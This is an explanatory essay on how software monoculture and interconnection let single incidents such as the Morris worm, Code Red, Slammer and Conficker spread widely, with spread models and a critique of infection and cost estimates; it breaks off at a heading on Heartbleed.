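# How single software incidents grew through monoculture and interconnection

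## Why identical and connected software fails together

A software incident is a single flaw, attack or faulty update, however many victims it has. Most incidents harm one organisation or a handful, but a few harm thousands at once. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread so fast across the early internet that important institutions disconnected from it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike left Windows computers around the world unable to restart.

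Insurers and governments both worry about such incidents but do not agree on what to call them. In *Systemic Cyber Risk* (2022), Forscey, Bateman and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of the term. The insurer AIG used it for any cyber event that could hit many companies at the same time, while the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, looks at risks concentrated enough to threaten the security or economy of the United States. Reports from the Swiss Re Institute in 2017 and the EastWest Institute in 2019 concluded that no past event had qualified. The analytics firm Cyberhedge, however, applied the label to the SolarWinds breach, which came to light in 2020 and in which attackers reached many organisations through one software supplier. The label depends on whose losses the speaker has in mind. Counting each flaw, attack or update once, and then measuring how far it reached, avoids this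 disagreement.

### Sameness and connection

A software monoculture is a population of computers that run the same software and so share its flaws. The word comes from farming. Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* reports that in 1970 more than 70% of American farmers grew the same variety of high-yield corn, and a blight that variety was vulnerable to destroyed more than 15% of the corn in North America. Far more of the crop was exposed than died, and that difference matters for software too.

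Software copies resemble one another more closely than plants do, because two copies of the same version of a program carry exactly the same mistakes. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, points out that animals' offspring, by contrast, vary slightly in their genes, so a new threat is likely to leave some survivors.

Engineers call the failure of several components together from one cause a common-mode failure. A hospital with two generators still has power if one wears out, but if both draw on the same tank and the fuel is bad, both fail. Software makes this worse, because a backup computer usually runs the same program as the computer it backs up. *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, an article in Lawfare by the security specialist Dan Geer, quotes a warning from the US standards institute NIST about design faults that cause "redundant copies of the same software process to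 fail under identical conditions". Geer's later essay *A Rubicon* argues that duplicates protect against random breakdowns, but only give an intelligent attacker more machines to break into with the same method. Protection against the attacker requires a different mechanism that does the same job.

The other cause of large incidents is interconnection, meaning the network links, shared credentials, update channels and business dependencies along which a failure spreads. Interconnection can do great damage even when the connected systems have no flaw in common. On 14 August 2003, power lines in northern Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut off. Their load shifted to neighbouring lines, which shut off in turn, and nearly 50 million people in Canada and the eastern United States lost power. In *Cyber Security* (2004), Randal Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, uses the blackout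 to show how connection spreads a local fault widely.

Forscey and colleagues call the two patterns contagion and chain reaction. In a contagion, identical copies of a component fail at once or in quick succession, as when one exploit works on every installation of a product. In a chain reaction, one component fails and then everything that depends on it fails. For example, if attackers disable an exchange point where networks hand traffic to one another, the firms that relied on it can no longer serve their customers, and those customers can no longer serve theirs. A contagion that strikes several critical components can start several chain reactions.

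On 4 October 2021, an error inside one company cut billions of people off from Facebook and Instagram for about six hours. No flaw in their own phones or computers contributed. Geer's claim in the Heartbleed essay that "Only monocultures enable Internet-scale failure" is therefore too strong if monoculture means identical machines.

Sameness determines how many systems a single flaw can break, while interconnection determines how many of them the failure reaches and how quickly. Interconnection can also spread the damage to systems that do not have the flaw. Picker describes the monoculture problem as one of "a homogenous, connected system", which can be addressed by changing either property. Ten computers could run ten different operating systems and stay connected, or all run Windows and stay isolated, and either arrangement would stop a Windows virus from infecting all ten. Picker thought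 isolation was much cheaper. The history of the personal computer fits his account. The stand-alone machines of the 1980s could catch viruses only from shared floppy disks, which spread them slowly, and viruses were not a major problem until email and the web connected the machines.

If an infection can spread freely inside a company, a very small chance that each employee lets one in can add up to a large chance that every computer is infected. Geer's 2005 article *monoculture on the back of the envelope* assumes that any infection that gets into a company will spread to every computer there. If each of *y* employees has a chance *x* of letting an infection in, the chance that the whole company is infected is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. For a company of 5,000 people, that chance passes one half when *x* is only about 1 in 7,200, and for 100,000 people, when *x* is about 1 in 144,000. Unhindered spread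 is the worst case, and a company with barriers between its departments would do better.

### Tight coupling

How far a failure travels also depends on whether anyone has time to stop it. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who worked on this problem after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, called a system tightly coupled when one failure passes to the next part before anyone can step in. His book *Normal Accidents*, in a passage that Hidden Cove's *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes, describes tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A shop with a month's stock is loosely coupled to its supplier, because it has weeks to replace a missed delivery. A factory that receives parts an hour before it needs them is tightly coupled, because a missed delivery stops the line.

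Perrow thought tight coupling was most dangerous when combined with complexity, by which he meant that parts interact in ways no single operator can foresee. According to *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his theory from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality agency, a system with both properties becomes more likely over time to have a major accident whatever its managers do to make it safer, which is why he called such accidents "normal". Some safety researchers consider this too pessimistic, but one can reject it and still accept the more modest claim that speed and surprise make small faults harder to contain.

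The Facebook outage had both properties. During routine maintenance, someone entered a faulty command that disconnected all of the company's data centres. An auditing program should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through. The servers that direct internet users to Facebook then withdrew their own addresses from public view without any human decision. The network failure also kept engineers from reaching the equipment they had to repair, even in person.

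*Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2011) later applied Perrow's idea to software design. He contrasts modular programs, whose parts interact only at narrow, well-defined points, with integrated programs, whose parts depend heavily on one another. In a modular program, an error tends to stay where it started, and an intruder who breaks into one application cannot as easily reach the core of the operating system. His evidence came from Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who compared open-source and commercial programs that did similar jobs and found that changing one component affected many more of the other components in the commercial programs. Those researchers could not examine Microsoft's code, however, and Perrow conceded that he could not prove his claim that insecure software, much of it Microsoft's, was behind the intrusions of the time.

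### An example with 1,000 machines

Suppose each type of software has a 10% chance every year of a fatal flaw that disables every machine running it. If 1,000 machines all run the same type, then on average all of them fail in one year out of ten and none fail in the other nine. The expected loss, or average over many years, is 100 machines a year.

Suppose instead that the machines are divided among ten types, with 100 machines of each, and that a flaw in one type doesn't affect the chance of a flaw in another. Each type loses 10 machines a year on average, so the expected loss is still 100. The chance of at least one incident rises to about 65%, because the chance that all ten types get through the year is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

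| | One type | Ten independent types |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 100 machines | 100 machines |
| Average number of incidents per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one incident in a year | 10% | about 65% |
| Largest possible single incident | 1,000 machines | 100 machines |
| Chance of losing at least half the machines in a year | 10% | about 0.16% |
| Chance of losing every machine in a year | 10% | one in ten billion |

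Monoculture can therefore make incidents rarer but the worst ones larger. The single-type population looks ten times safer if judged by its number of incidents, but far more dangerous if judged by its worst year. A long quiet spell is also weak evidence of safety. A single-type population has a 48% chance of passing seven years without any incident, compared with well under one in a thousand for a population with ten types. Geer warns in *Resolved* that as the intervals between failures grow, people conclude that they are safe and come to depend on the system even more, which makes the next failure more harmful.

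Whether the ten-type arrangement is better depends on how the groups of machines rely on one another. If a company can carry on with any one group working, ten types make a complete stoppage almost impossible. But if it needs all ten, because one group handles orders, another payments and another deliveries, then any single flaw stops the business, and diversity raises the yearly chance of a stoppage from 10% to 65%. Ownership also matters. If ten companies each use a different type throughout, the population is diverse, but every company is still a monoculture with a 10% chance each year of losing all its machines.

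Real software is also not split into equal shares. If 500 of the machines run one popular type and the other 500 are spread evenly over fifty small types, and every type still has a 10% chance of an incident each year, the expected loss remains 100 machines a year. There are about five incidents a year on average, nearly all of them small, and the popular type accounts for one incident in 51 but half of all the machines lost. This is an example of a heavy tail, a distribution in which rare, very large events account for much of the total. The average is hard to learn from experience because there is a 35% chance that the popular type gets through a whole decade unharmed, and anyone who relied on that decade would put the yearly loss at about 50, half the true figure. In *A Rubicon*, Geer traces heavy tails in computer failures to hidden correlation, meaning systems that share a dependence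 nobody has noticed, and expects most days to get better but some to be worse than any before. Checking whether the largest losses have in fact grown that way requires the record of incidents.

### What the example leaves out

In the example, a flaw simultaneously disables every machine that has it. In practice, a vulnerable machine is unharmed until something carries the failure to it. Diversity also slows this spread, since a worm wastes many of its attempts on machines it cannot infect. Geer's 2005 article cites work by Sean Gorman of George Mason University that found conditions worsened sharply once a single platform reached 43% of the communicating machines. Data from the worm outbreaks of 2001 to 2003 let researchers write an equation for the spread.

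The fixed 10% is also unrealistic because attackers choose their targets. Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure*, written after the CrowdStrike outage, puts Windows on roughly 73% of the world's desktop computers and says this is why it is such a popular target. An attacker who finds one flaw in a common system can use it everywhere with almost no extra effort, whereas attacking ten types takes ten separate efforts. If popularity raised the yearly chance for the single type from 10% to 30%, its expected loss would triple to 300 machines, and monoculture would be worse on average as well as in the worst case.

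Uniformity also makes machines easier to protect. One supplier can write one patch, and a manager can install it the same way on 1,000 identical machines and know that all are covered. Geer conceded in 2005 that a monoculture makes strongly consistent management possible. If such management cut the chance of a fatal flaw to 5%, the single-type population would lose 50 machines a year on average, half as many as the diverse one. A quick patch can also save machines that a spreading failure has not yet reached. But if the patch comes too late or is itself faulty, all 1,000 machines could still fail.

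Machines that fail together also take longer to repair. Suppose that one crew can rebuild 100 machines a day. After an incident that hits 100 machines, the crew finishes in a day, and 100 machine-days of work are lost. After an incident that hits 1,000, the last batch waits ten days, and 5,500 machine-days are lost. On average, the single type loses 550 machine-days a year and the ten types about 100, provided that their incidents do not overlap. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* reaches the same conclusion with a formal model. Diversification normally leaves the expected loss unchanged, but simultaneous software failures lengthen the repairs, so even a firm indifferent to risk gains from diversity.

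Different types are also never wholly independent. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* starts from the fact that different products can share vulnerabilities. If all ten types contained the same flawed component, that flaw would take down all 1,000 machines, and the one-in-ten-billion figure would no longer hold.

However, machines of the same type are seldom identical in use. In 2011, Perrow argued that an operating-system monoculture of about 90% had not already done far more damage because the operating system is only one layer. The machines sit on different networks, behind different firewalls, with millions of different configurations of protective software, so a worm might infect millions of computers and still miss most of the people online. He nevertheless judged that virtually all critical infrastructure in the United States was at risk of a normal accident.

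## The Morris worm, 1988

The Morris worm began to spread on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the internet linked about 60,000 machines, most of them at universities, laboratories and government agencies. Within three days the New York Times had named Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, as the worm's author. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford calls the worm the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

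Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, was one of several people who analyzed the program in the following days. He published the details in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) and a history of the outbreak in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes an independent analysis by a team at MIT, of which Eichin and Rochlis were members. The program was a worm because it spread without a person's help, but Eichin and Rochlis, like most newspapers, called it a virus.

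### Four ways in

The worm attacked computers running versions of Unix derived from the University of California, Berkeley's distribution. Its first way in was sendmail, the program that handled email on most of these machines. Sendmail's debugging mode let a tester address a message to a command instead of a person. The worm used this mode to send a message containing its own commands, which the receiving machine then ran. Several people had told Berkeley during an earlier release that the mode was on by default, but the next release and Sun's versions still had it on.

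The second way in was finger, a service that gave out public information about a machine's users. The finger program set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request and did not check whether the request fitted. The worm sent 536 bytes, causing what programmers call a buffer overflow. The excess overwrote the computer's record of what to do next, and the machine ran instructions hidden inside the request.

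The other two ways in did not depend on a programming mistake. Berkeley Unix encrypted users' passwords but stored them in a file that anyone on the machine could read. The worm encrypted its guesses and compared the results with the file. It tried the user's name forwards and backwards, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's online dictionary. Some sites found that this broke more than half of their passwords. Many people used the same password on several machines, so a correct guess could give the worm access to the others too.

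Users could also list machines they trusted, and anyone logging in from one of them did not need a password. A Defense Department official compared this to an office building that checks visitors at the entrance but leaves the inner doors unlocked. At MIT's Statistics Center, the worm entered one Sun workstation through a guest account with a weak password and then spread to every computer in the centre. Staff tried for some time to remove it, but the machines kept reinfecting one another.

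Whichever way it entered, the worm first copied a 99-line program to the victim's computer, which translated it into a form it could run. This program connected back to the attacking machine and fetched the rest of the worm.

### Why the machines slowed down

The worm had no code for destroying or altering data, and it almost never gained administrator privileges. Spafford judged it "benign in intent" in his 1988 analysis, but in a later paper he argued that nobody could read its author's motive from the code, and pointed out that the worm had no mechanism to stop its own spread.

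The worm did its damage by running many copies on the same machine. One copy used little of a computer's time, but dozens left none for anything else. Morris's program included a check against this. Each new copy looked for another on the same machine, and if it found one, one of the two, chosen at random, would quit.

However, one copy in seven skipped the check for other copies and ran indefinitely. Spafford suspected that this was meant to stop administrators from using a fake worm to make the real ones quit, and he thought it was the most likely main cause of the overload. A computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts to infect it through finger in about seven hours. If a machine let in 225 copies, about 32 would run indefinitely, even if the check worked perfectly on the rest.

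The check did not work perfectly. A copy that was supposed to quit finished a round of password guessing before it stopped, so it was still running when newer copies arrived. Eichin and Rochlis also found timing errors. If several copies started within a few seconds of each other on a clean machine, most of them failed to register and no later check could remove them. On a slow machine, copies often gave up waiting for each other's replies and kept running. Overload therefore made the check more likely to fail, which added to the overload.

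The worm also tried to infect at least one new machine in each main cycle. When it could not reach a distant machine, it tried one on the local network, often one it had already infected. Spafford concluded that the number of copies on a local network could grow exponentially.

The worm's effects appeared within hours. At 11:49 pm it reached a machine that linked the University of Utah to the internet, and in the next hour the average number of processes waiting to run rose to 100, compared with fewer than 10 normally on such a machine. Princeton's main computer reached 68 and crashed. At Purdue the next morning, Spafford could not open his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He assumed that a recurring hardware fault had returned and asked for a restart.

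The overload also led to the worm's discovery. Eichin and Rochlis thought the faulty check was critical to the worm's failure, because administrators noticed their machines slowing down and looked for the cause. A version that kept to one copy per machine might have reached as many computers and done far less harm that night, but it would have been much harder to find.

### The machines it could not infect

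The worm could run on only two kinds of computer, the VAX from Digital Equipment Corporation and the Sun-3 from Sun Microsystems. It carried a ready-made version of itself for each and tried both on every machine it entered. Neither version ran on any other kind of computer, although the attempt still used some computing time.

Sharing an operating system was therefore not enough to put a machine at risk. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report on the incident by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, cites a Berkeley researcher's estimate that about three-quarters of the computers on the internet ran some version of Unix. Far fewer caught the worm. The University of Pennsylvania's logs recorded 210 attempts by the worm in twelve hours, but none of the machines it attacked was susceptible.

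Small differences between similar machines affected whether the worm's attacks worked. Digital's own version of Unix, Ultrix, shipped without a finger service and with sendmail's debugging mode turned off. The finger attack worked on a VAX running Berkeley's software, but on a Sun it only crashed the finger program.

This protection was weaker than it looked, because it depended partly on Morris having prepared the worm for only two kinds of machine, and an attacker can prepare for more. Spafford noted that a programmer could have written a working finger attack for the Sun within hours. The program that fetched the worm's files also had room for twenty files, and Morris used only three.

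The worm also disrupted some people whose computers did not run Unix. At MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, graduate students switched off network equipment on Thursday morning to contain the worm. This also disconnected machines that did not run Unix, and after their users complained, the students turned the equipment back on and unplugged the Unix machines instead.

Spafford opposed greater diversity as a remedy. He argued that incompatible software would hinder communication and leave fewer people with the knowledge to fight an attack, while a determined attacker would still get through. The repair work gives his argument some support, since officials at one large supplier told GAO that a single fix required about twelve different patches for their various computers and versions of Unix. But this argument concerns recovery, and Pennsylvania's machines were not infected.

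### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Nobody counted the computers the worm infected. Accounts usually put the number at 6,000, or a tenth of the internet, and the Tom's Hardware anniversary article *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out* still gives this estimate.

On the evening of Thursday 3 November, two MIT officials, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. The 60,000 came from a talk at an engineering meeting the month before. Eichin and Rochlis admit that the 10% was "a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters then applied MIT's 10% to the whole internet. Some explained the calculation, but others reported only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

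GAO found no official estimate, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. It also noted that other sites did not have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford's history gives a figure of less than 5% of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000. *A Tour of the Worm*, by Donn Seeley of the University of Utah, gives only "hundreds or thousands".

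Reports from individual sites differed too much to extrapolate from any one of them. At SRI, a research institute in California, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found the worm on between a third and a half of them. A message from Stanford that week reported that the worm had infected most of the campus's 2,500 or so Unix machines. If that was right, Stanford alone had more infections than the bottom of the Harvard range, but the message was an early mailing-list report, not a survey. A total of a few thousand infections fits most of the evidence, but any comparison of the worm's share of the internet with that of later incidents is also uncertain.

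The cost is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million. The low end is almost certainly too low, because two government laboratories together reported more than that: NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its losses at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at $100,000, mostly for staff time. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, court documents gave a range of $200 to $53,000 per site, which is less than either laboratory reported. GAO found no lasting damage, so nearly all the cost was people's time and lost computing, which each site measured in its own way or not at all. Computer experts told GAO that with slight changes the worm could have erased files.

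### Sharing the fixes by hand

No organisation was in charge of responding. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere captured copies of the worm, worked out what it did, and shared their findings by telephone, mailing list and public bulletin board. Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a fix for sendmail just before six on Thursday morning. He also suggested renaming the Unix programs that the worm needed to assemble itself on a new machine, which would block it however it got in.

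The sendmail correction was not enough by itself. That afternoon Purdue found that the worm had reinfected corrected machines through finger. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the finger attack at about eight that morning, but his colleagues did not read his message for more than twelve hours. Bostic sent out corrections for both programs on Thursday evening, but they arrived damaged, and many sites did not receive them until the next day. Meanwhile, Purdue had found a much simpler defence. The worm needed to create a file called "sh" in a particular directory, so creating a directory of that name there first made it fail.

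Many administrators had reacted to the first reports by turning off their mail or disconnecting from the network. Disconnecting protected a clean machine, but turning off only the mail left it open to the worm's other ways in and blocked the messages that explained how to remove the worm. Some of these machines also relayed mail for other sites, which then missed the warnings too.

One of the delayed messages could have saved a great deal of work. Morris had telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 on Thursday morning with three steps to stop the worm. One step dealt with the finger flaw, which people studying the worm did not find until hours later. The message got stuck at a mail relay that was out of service for most of the crisis, and according to Spafford it took well over 24 hours to get through.

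The Defense Communications Agency also cut the mail links between the military network and the research network from Thursday morning until Friday morning. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected throughout, and Eichin and Rochlis credit this for the two groups' ability to work together. Disconnecting could be a sensible choice for a single site, but each site that did so left the others with less information, and the network was the quickest way to distribute fixes.

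Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, but some had still not reconnected almost a month later. Participants at a meeting in Baltimore on 8 November concluded that informal contacts among Unix programmers had stopped the worm, and they recommended a permanent crisis centre.

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, then founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. GAO dates the founding to mid-November. Spafford attributes it to both the worm and a separate break-in on 29 November, after which officials cut the military network's links again. CERT began with a core of five people and more than 100 specialists on call. It could coordinate a response and circulate information about flaws, but it had no authority to make anyone act.

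That left each site to install fixes itself. In October 1988, Berkeley had sent out a fix for a flaw in another Unix program, which transferred files between computers. The research company Mitre installed it on many of its machines, but in the weeks after the worm, intruders used the flaw to enter one that Mitre had missed.

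## Code Red and Slammer, 2001 to 2003

Several worms followed the Morris worm, but none spread widely until July 2001, when Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's software for serving web pages. Like Morris's attack on the finger program, Code Red used a buffer overflow. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June. *Code-Red*, a study of the outbreak by Moore, Shannon and claffy, dates Microsoft's patch to 26 June, while Computerworld's *Study* puts it in mid-June. The worm appeared on 12 July, so the owners of vulnerable machines had at least 16 days to install the patch.

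### A better random seed

Code Red generated internet addresses at random and tried to break into any machine it found there. Computers usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The first version of the worm used fixed seeds, so every infected machine tried the same lists of addresses in the same order. Newly infected machines only repeated earlier attempts, and the worm spread slowly. Moore and colleagues monitored a network that held one in every 256 internet addresses and saw infected machines probe the same 23 addresses in it.

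A second version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. It was almost identical, but its seed differed from machine to machine, so each newly infected machine searched a different part of the internet and the number of infections multiplied. By midnight UTC, when the worm was programmed to stop spreading, it had infected 359,104 machines. At its peak it infected more than 2,000 a minute.

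Most of the victims the researchers could classify were not professionally run web servers. Many had home or small-business internet connections, and the number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening. The researchers suspected that many were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. Some of the largest clusters of infected machines were on Microsoft's networks. The worm's probes also crashed or restarted some routers, modems and printers that it could not infect.

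News coverage did little to speed up patching. From 24 July, the researchers tested 10,000 of the infected addresses every day and found that the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day until the worm started spreading again on 1 August. The share then rose from 32% to 64%. By 14 August, owners had patched about 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom but only 13% in China.

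The count of 359,104 is better evidence than the figure of 6,000 for the Morris worm because it comes from observed probes. But it counts addresses rather than machines, and many internet providers give a machine a new address each time it connects. Over two weeks in August, the researchers saw two million infected addresses, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. A one-day count avoids most of this inflation, but it can be too low because several machines may share one public address.

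### How Computer Economics reached $2.6 billion

The most widely repeated estimate of Code Red's cost, $2.6 billion, came from the research firm Computer Economics and is quoted in the first lines of the study by Moore and colleagues. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the total consisted of $1.1 billion for cleaning infected systems and inspecting more than 8 million servers, and $1.5 billion for lost productivity. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2001) reports that the firm assumed about a million infected servers, nearly three times the number measured on 19 July.

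The firm's assumptions also changed as the outbreak went on. Computerworld reported an earlier estimate of about $2 billion, based on 760,000 infected computers, with $1.29 billion for repairs and $716 million for lost productivity. The final estimate assumed more infected machines but lower repair costs, even though those costs now included the inspections. Estimated lost productivity per infected machine rose from about $940 to $1,500.

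That is a lot for machines whose users often did not know they were running a web server. Restarting a computer removed the original worm, and the patch kept it out. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that attacked the same flaw from 4 August, took more work to remove because it left a back door that survived a restart. If the firm had used the measured 359,000 machines at $1,500 each, lost productivity would have been about $540 million. This would be too low if the August outbreaks infected many additional machines, but nobody has a reliable count of those. Inspections cost money even when a server was not infected, since every owner of the software had to check.

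Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002) lists Code Red at $2.62 billion without explaining the method. Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) called the method behind such worldwide estimates "basically anecdotal" in a report for Congress, *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*. Johansmeyer (2026) found in *Rewriting History* that ten of 24 costly cyber events since 1998 still had only one cost estimate, or several identical ones. The Code Red figure is best read as a rough sign that the worm cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

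### Why a monoculture also speeds a worm up

The infection counts allow a much firmer analysis of the worm's speed. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described Code Red's spread with the logistic equation, which epidemiologists use for diseases that pass between people at random:

di/dt = K·i(1 − i)

Here *i* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, from 0 to 1, *t* is the time in hours, and di/dt is the rate at which that share rises. *K* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start of the outbreak.

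The equation follows from counting new infections. Of *N* vulnerable machines, *Ni* are infected. Each would infect *K* more per hour if all its targets were still clean, but only a share 1 − *i* of them are, so it infects *K*(1 − *i*). Together they cause *Ni* × *K*(1 − *i*) new infections per hour, and dividing by *N* gives the equation. Growth is exponential at first and slows as the worm runs out of clean machines. This assumes that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak.

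*K* depends on how common the vulnerable software is. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, give the formula for a worm that picks addresses at random:

K = rN / 2³²

Here *r* is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per hour, and 2³², about 4.3 billion, was the number of possible internet addresses at the time. Doubling either the scanning rate or the number of vulnerable machines doubles *K*.

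About 359,000 machines were vulnerable to Code Red, or one address in 12,000. At the observed rate of 11 probes a second, an infected machine would find about 3.3 of them an hour. Staniford and colleagues fitted a lower value, 1.8, to the recorded traffic. Machines that were switched off or probing more slowly may explain some of the difference. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley also cite router congestion and the countermeasures that users and internet providers took during the day.

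While *i* is small, 1 − *i* is close to 1 and the number of infections grows as e^(*Kt*), with a doubling time of ln 2 / *K*. For Code Red this is 0.693 / 1.8 = 0.385 hours, or about 23 minutes. Starting from a single machine, the worm would need about seven hours to infect half the vulnerable population. The second version appeared at about 10:00 UTC, and the fitted curve reaches the halfway point at about 17:00.

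When the worm restarted on 1 August, *K* was only about 0.7. The program had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to less than 40% of its earlier level. That estimate is probably too low, since Moore and colleagues found that only about a third of the infected machines had been patched by then and counted 275,000 infected addresses that day. The equation is better at describing the shape of an outbreak than at estimating the number of vulnerable machines.

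Sameness still had a large effect. If the 359,000 machines had been divided equally among ten web server programs with no flaws in common, a worm that attacked one program would have had a *K* of 0.18 and a doubling time of almost four hours. Starting from one machine, it would have infected about a dozen in the 14 hours that Code Red took to infect nearly the whole population. Diversity would have cut the number of possible victims to a tenth and given their owners days to install the patch.

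Code Red II exploited software monoculture within organisations. It aimed seven-eighths of its probes at addresses similar to the infected machine's own, and machines with similar addresses often belong to the same organisation and run the same software. A single infection that got past a company's firewall could therefore spread quickly inside.

### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database program and a desktop version of it. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses recorded in the first 30 minutes and estimates that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

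Slammer infected fewer machines than Code Red because fewer ran the vulnerable software, but it scanned far faster. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply or a timeout. Slammer fitted in a single 404-byte packet that could infect a machine without any reply, so an infected computer could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. In the early phase, each infected computer sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second.

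| | Code Red, second version | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 |
| Time since the patch | at least three weeks | six months |
| Infected addresses counted | 359,104 | 74,856 |
| Probes per second from each machine | about 11 | about 4,000 |
| *K* | 1.8 per hour | 7 per minute |
| Early doubling time, ln 2 / *K* | about 23 minutes | about 6 seconds |

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, gave longer doubling times, 8.5 seconds for Slammer and 37 minutes for Code Red. Both are close to 1/*K*, the time in which infections multiply by about 2.7, so Moore and colleagues probably left out the factor ln 2. Slammer was more than 200 times faster than Code Red on either calculation.

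Slammer contained no code to damage files, but its traffic clogged the networks it was on and crashed some of their equipment. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, airlines cancelled flights, and the 911 service in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of its data-entry terminals. After about three minutes, the congestion also slowed the worm's spread. One of the researchers, Nicholas Weaver, told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

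Administrators responded quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the type of traffic Slammer used, which was easy to recognise and had few other uses. This relieved the networks but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine. Blocking would have been harder if the worm had spread through ordinary web traffic, as Code Red did, because sites would have cut off their own visitors. In simulations, *Internet Quarantine* found that a containment system would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all the paths across the internet.

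Slammer's speed also weakened the case for diversity as a defence. *K* depends on the product of scanning rate and population, so a worm with Slammer's scanning rate would grow as fast among 1,000 vulnerable machines as Code Red did among 359,000. It could still infect no more than 1,000, so diversity would limit the damage even where it no longer slowed the spread. These outbreaks helped prompt Geer and others to argue later in 2003 that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk.

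### Default firewalls, automatic updates and Conficker

Similar worms followed, including Blaster in August 2003 and Sasser in the spring of 2004, which attacked flaws in Windows itself. They then became rarer, mainly because fewer machines accepted unsolicited connections from the internet. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a major update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default and urged users to accept automatic updates. Many home routers also blocked unsolicited connections.

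Firewalls and automatic updates both reduce *N* in the equation. If firewalls hide nine out of ten vulnerable machines, *K* falls by nine-tenths, just as it would if the machines were divided among ten types of software. Automatic updates reduce *N* further by patching machines before a worm arrives. In 2003, *Internet Quarantine* expressed doubt that hundreds of thousands of organisations would trust a central authority to install their patches, but Microsoft's update service later took over much of this patching. A slower worm also gives people time to clean up, and if they repair machines faster than the worm infects new ones, the outbreak dies out.

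Attackers also had less reason to write such worms. A worm that jams networks attracts attention, and criminals who steal card numbers or rent out infected computers do better unnoticed.

Conficker showed in November 2008 that a large outbreak was still possible. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about four weeks earlier. Estimates of its size ranged from a few million machines to more than ten million, but they relied heavily on counting addresses and had the same uncertainties as in 2001. Later variants also spread through USB sticks and by guessing weak passwords on shared folders, which let them bypass a firewall at the edge of a network. Inside an organisation, the worm found many similar machines that accepted connections from one another, and it infected hospital and military networks in Europe. It also turned off Windows' automatic updates on the machines it infected.

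Conficker did much less damage than a worm of its size could have. Its controllers used it briefly to distribute spam software and fake antivirus programs, while a group of companies and researchers registered or blocked many of the domains it was meant to receive instructions from. Millions of computers still remained infected for years because their owners had neither installed the patch nor removed the worm.

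## Flaws in widely used open-source libraries, from Heartbleed to Log4Shell

Microsoft could send a Windows patch directly to users' computers, but nobody can do that for much of the code inside other products. A software library is ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs, for example to encrypt a connection or compress a file. Many libraries are open source, meaning anyone can read, copy and reuse them, usually for free. A popular one can end up in millions of products even if only a handful of volunteers maintain it.

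Libraries also use other libraries. Suppose a hospital buys a booking system that includes a search tool, and the search tool uses a library to keep its records. That library is an indirect dependency of the booking system, and the hospital and the library's developers have probably never heard of each other. If the developers fix a flaw, the hospital can install the fix only after the search tool's makers, and then the booking company, release versions that include it, so one slow supplier delays everyone further along.

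### Heartbleed

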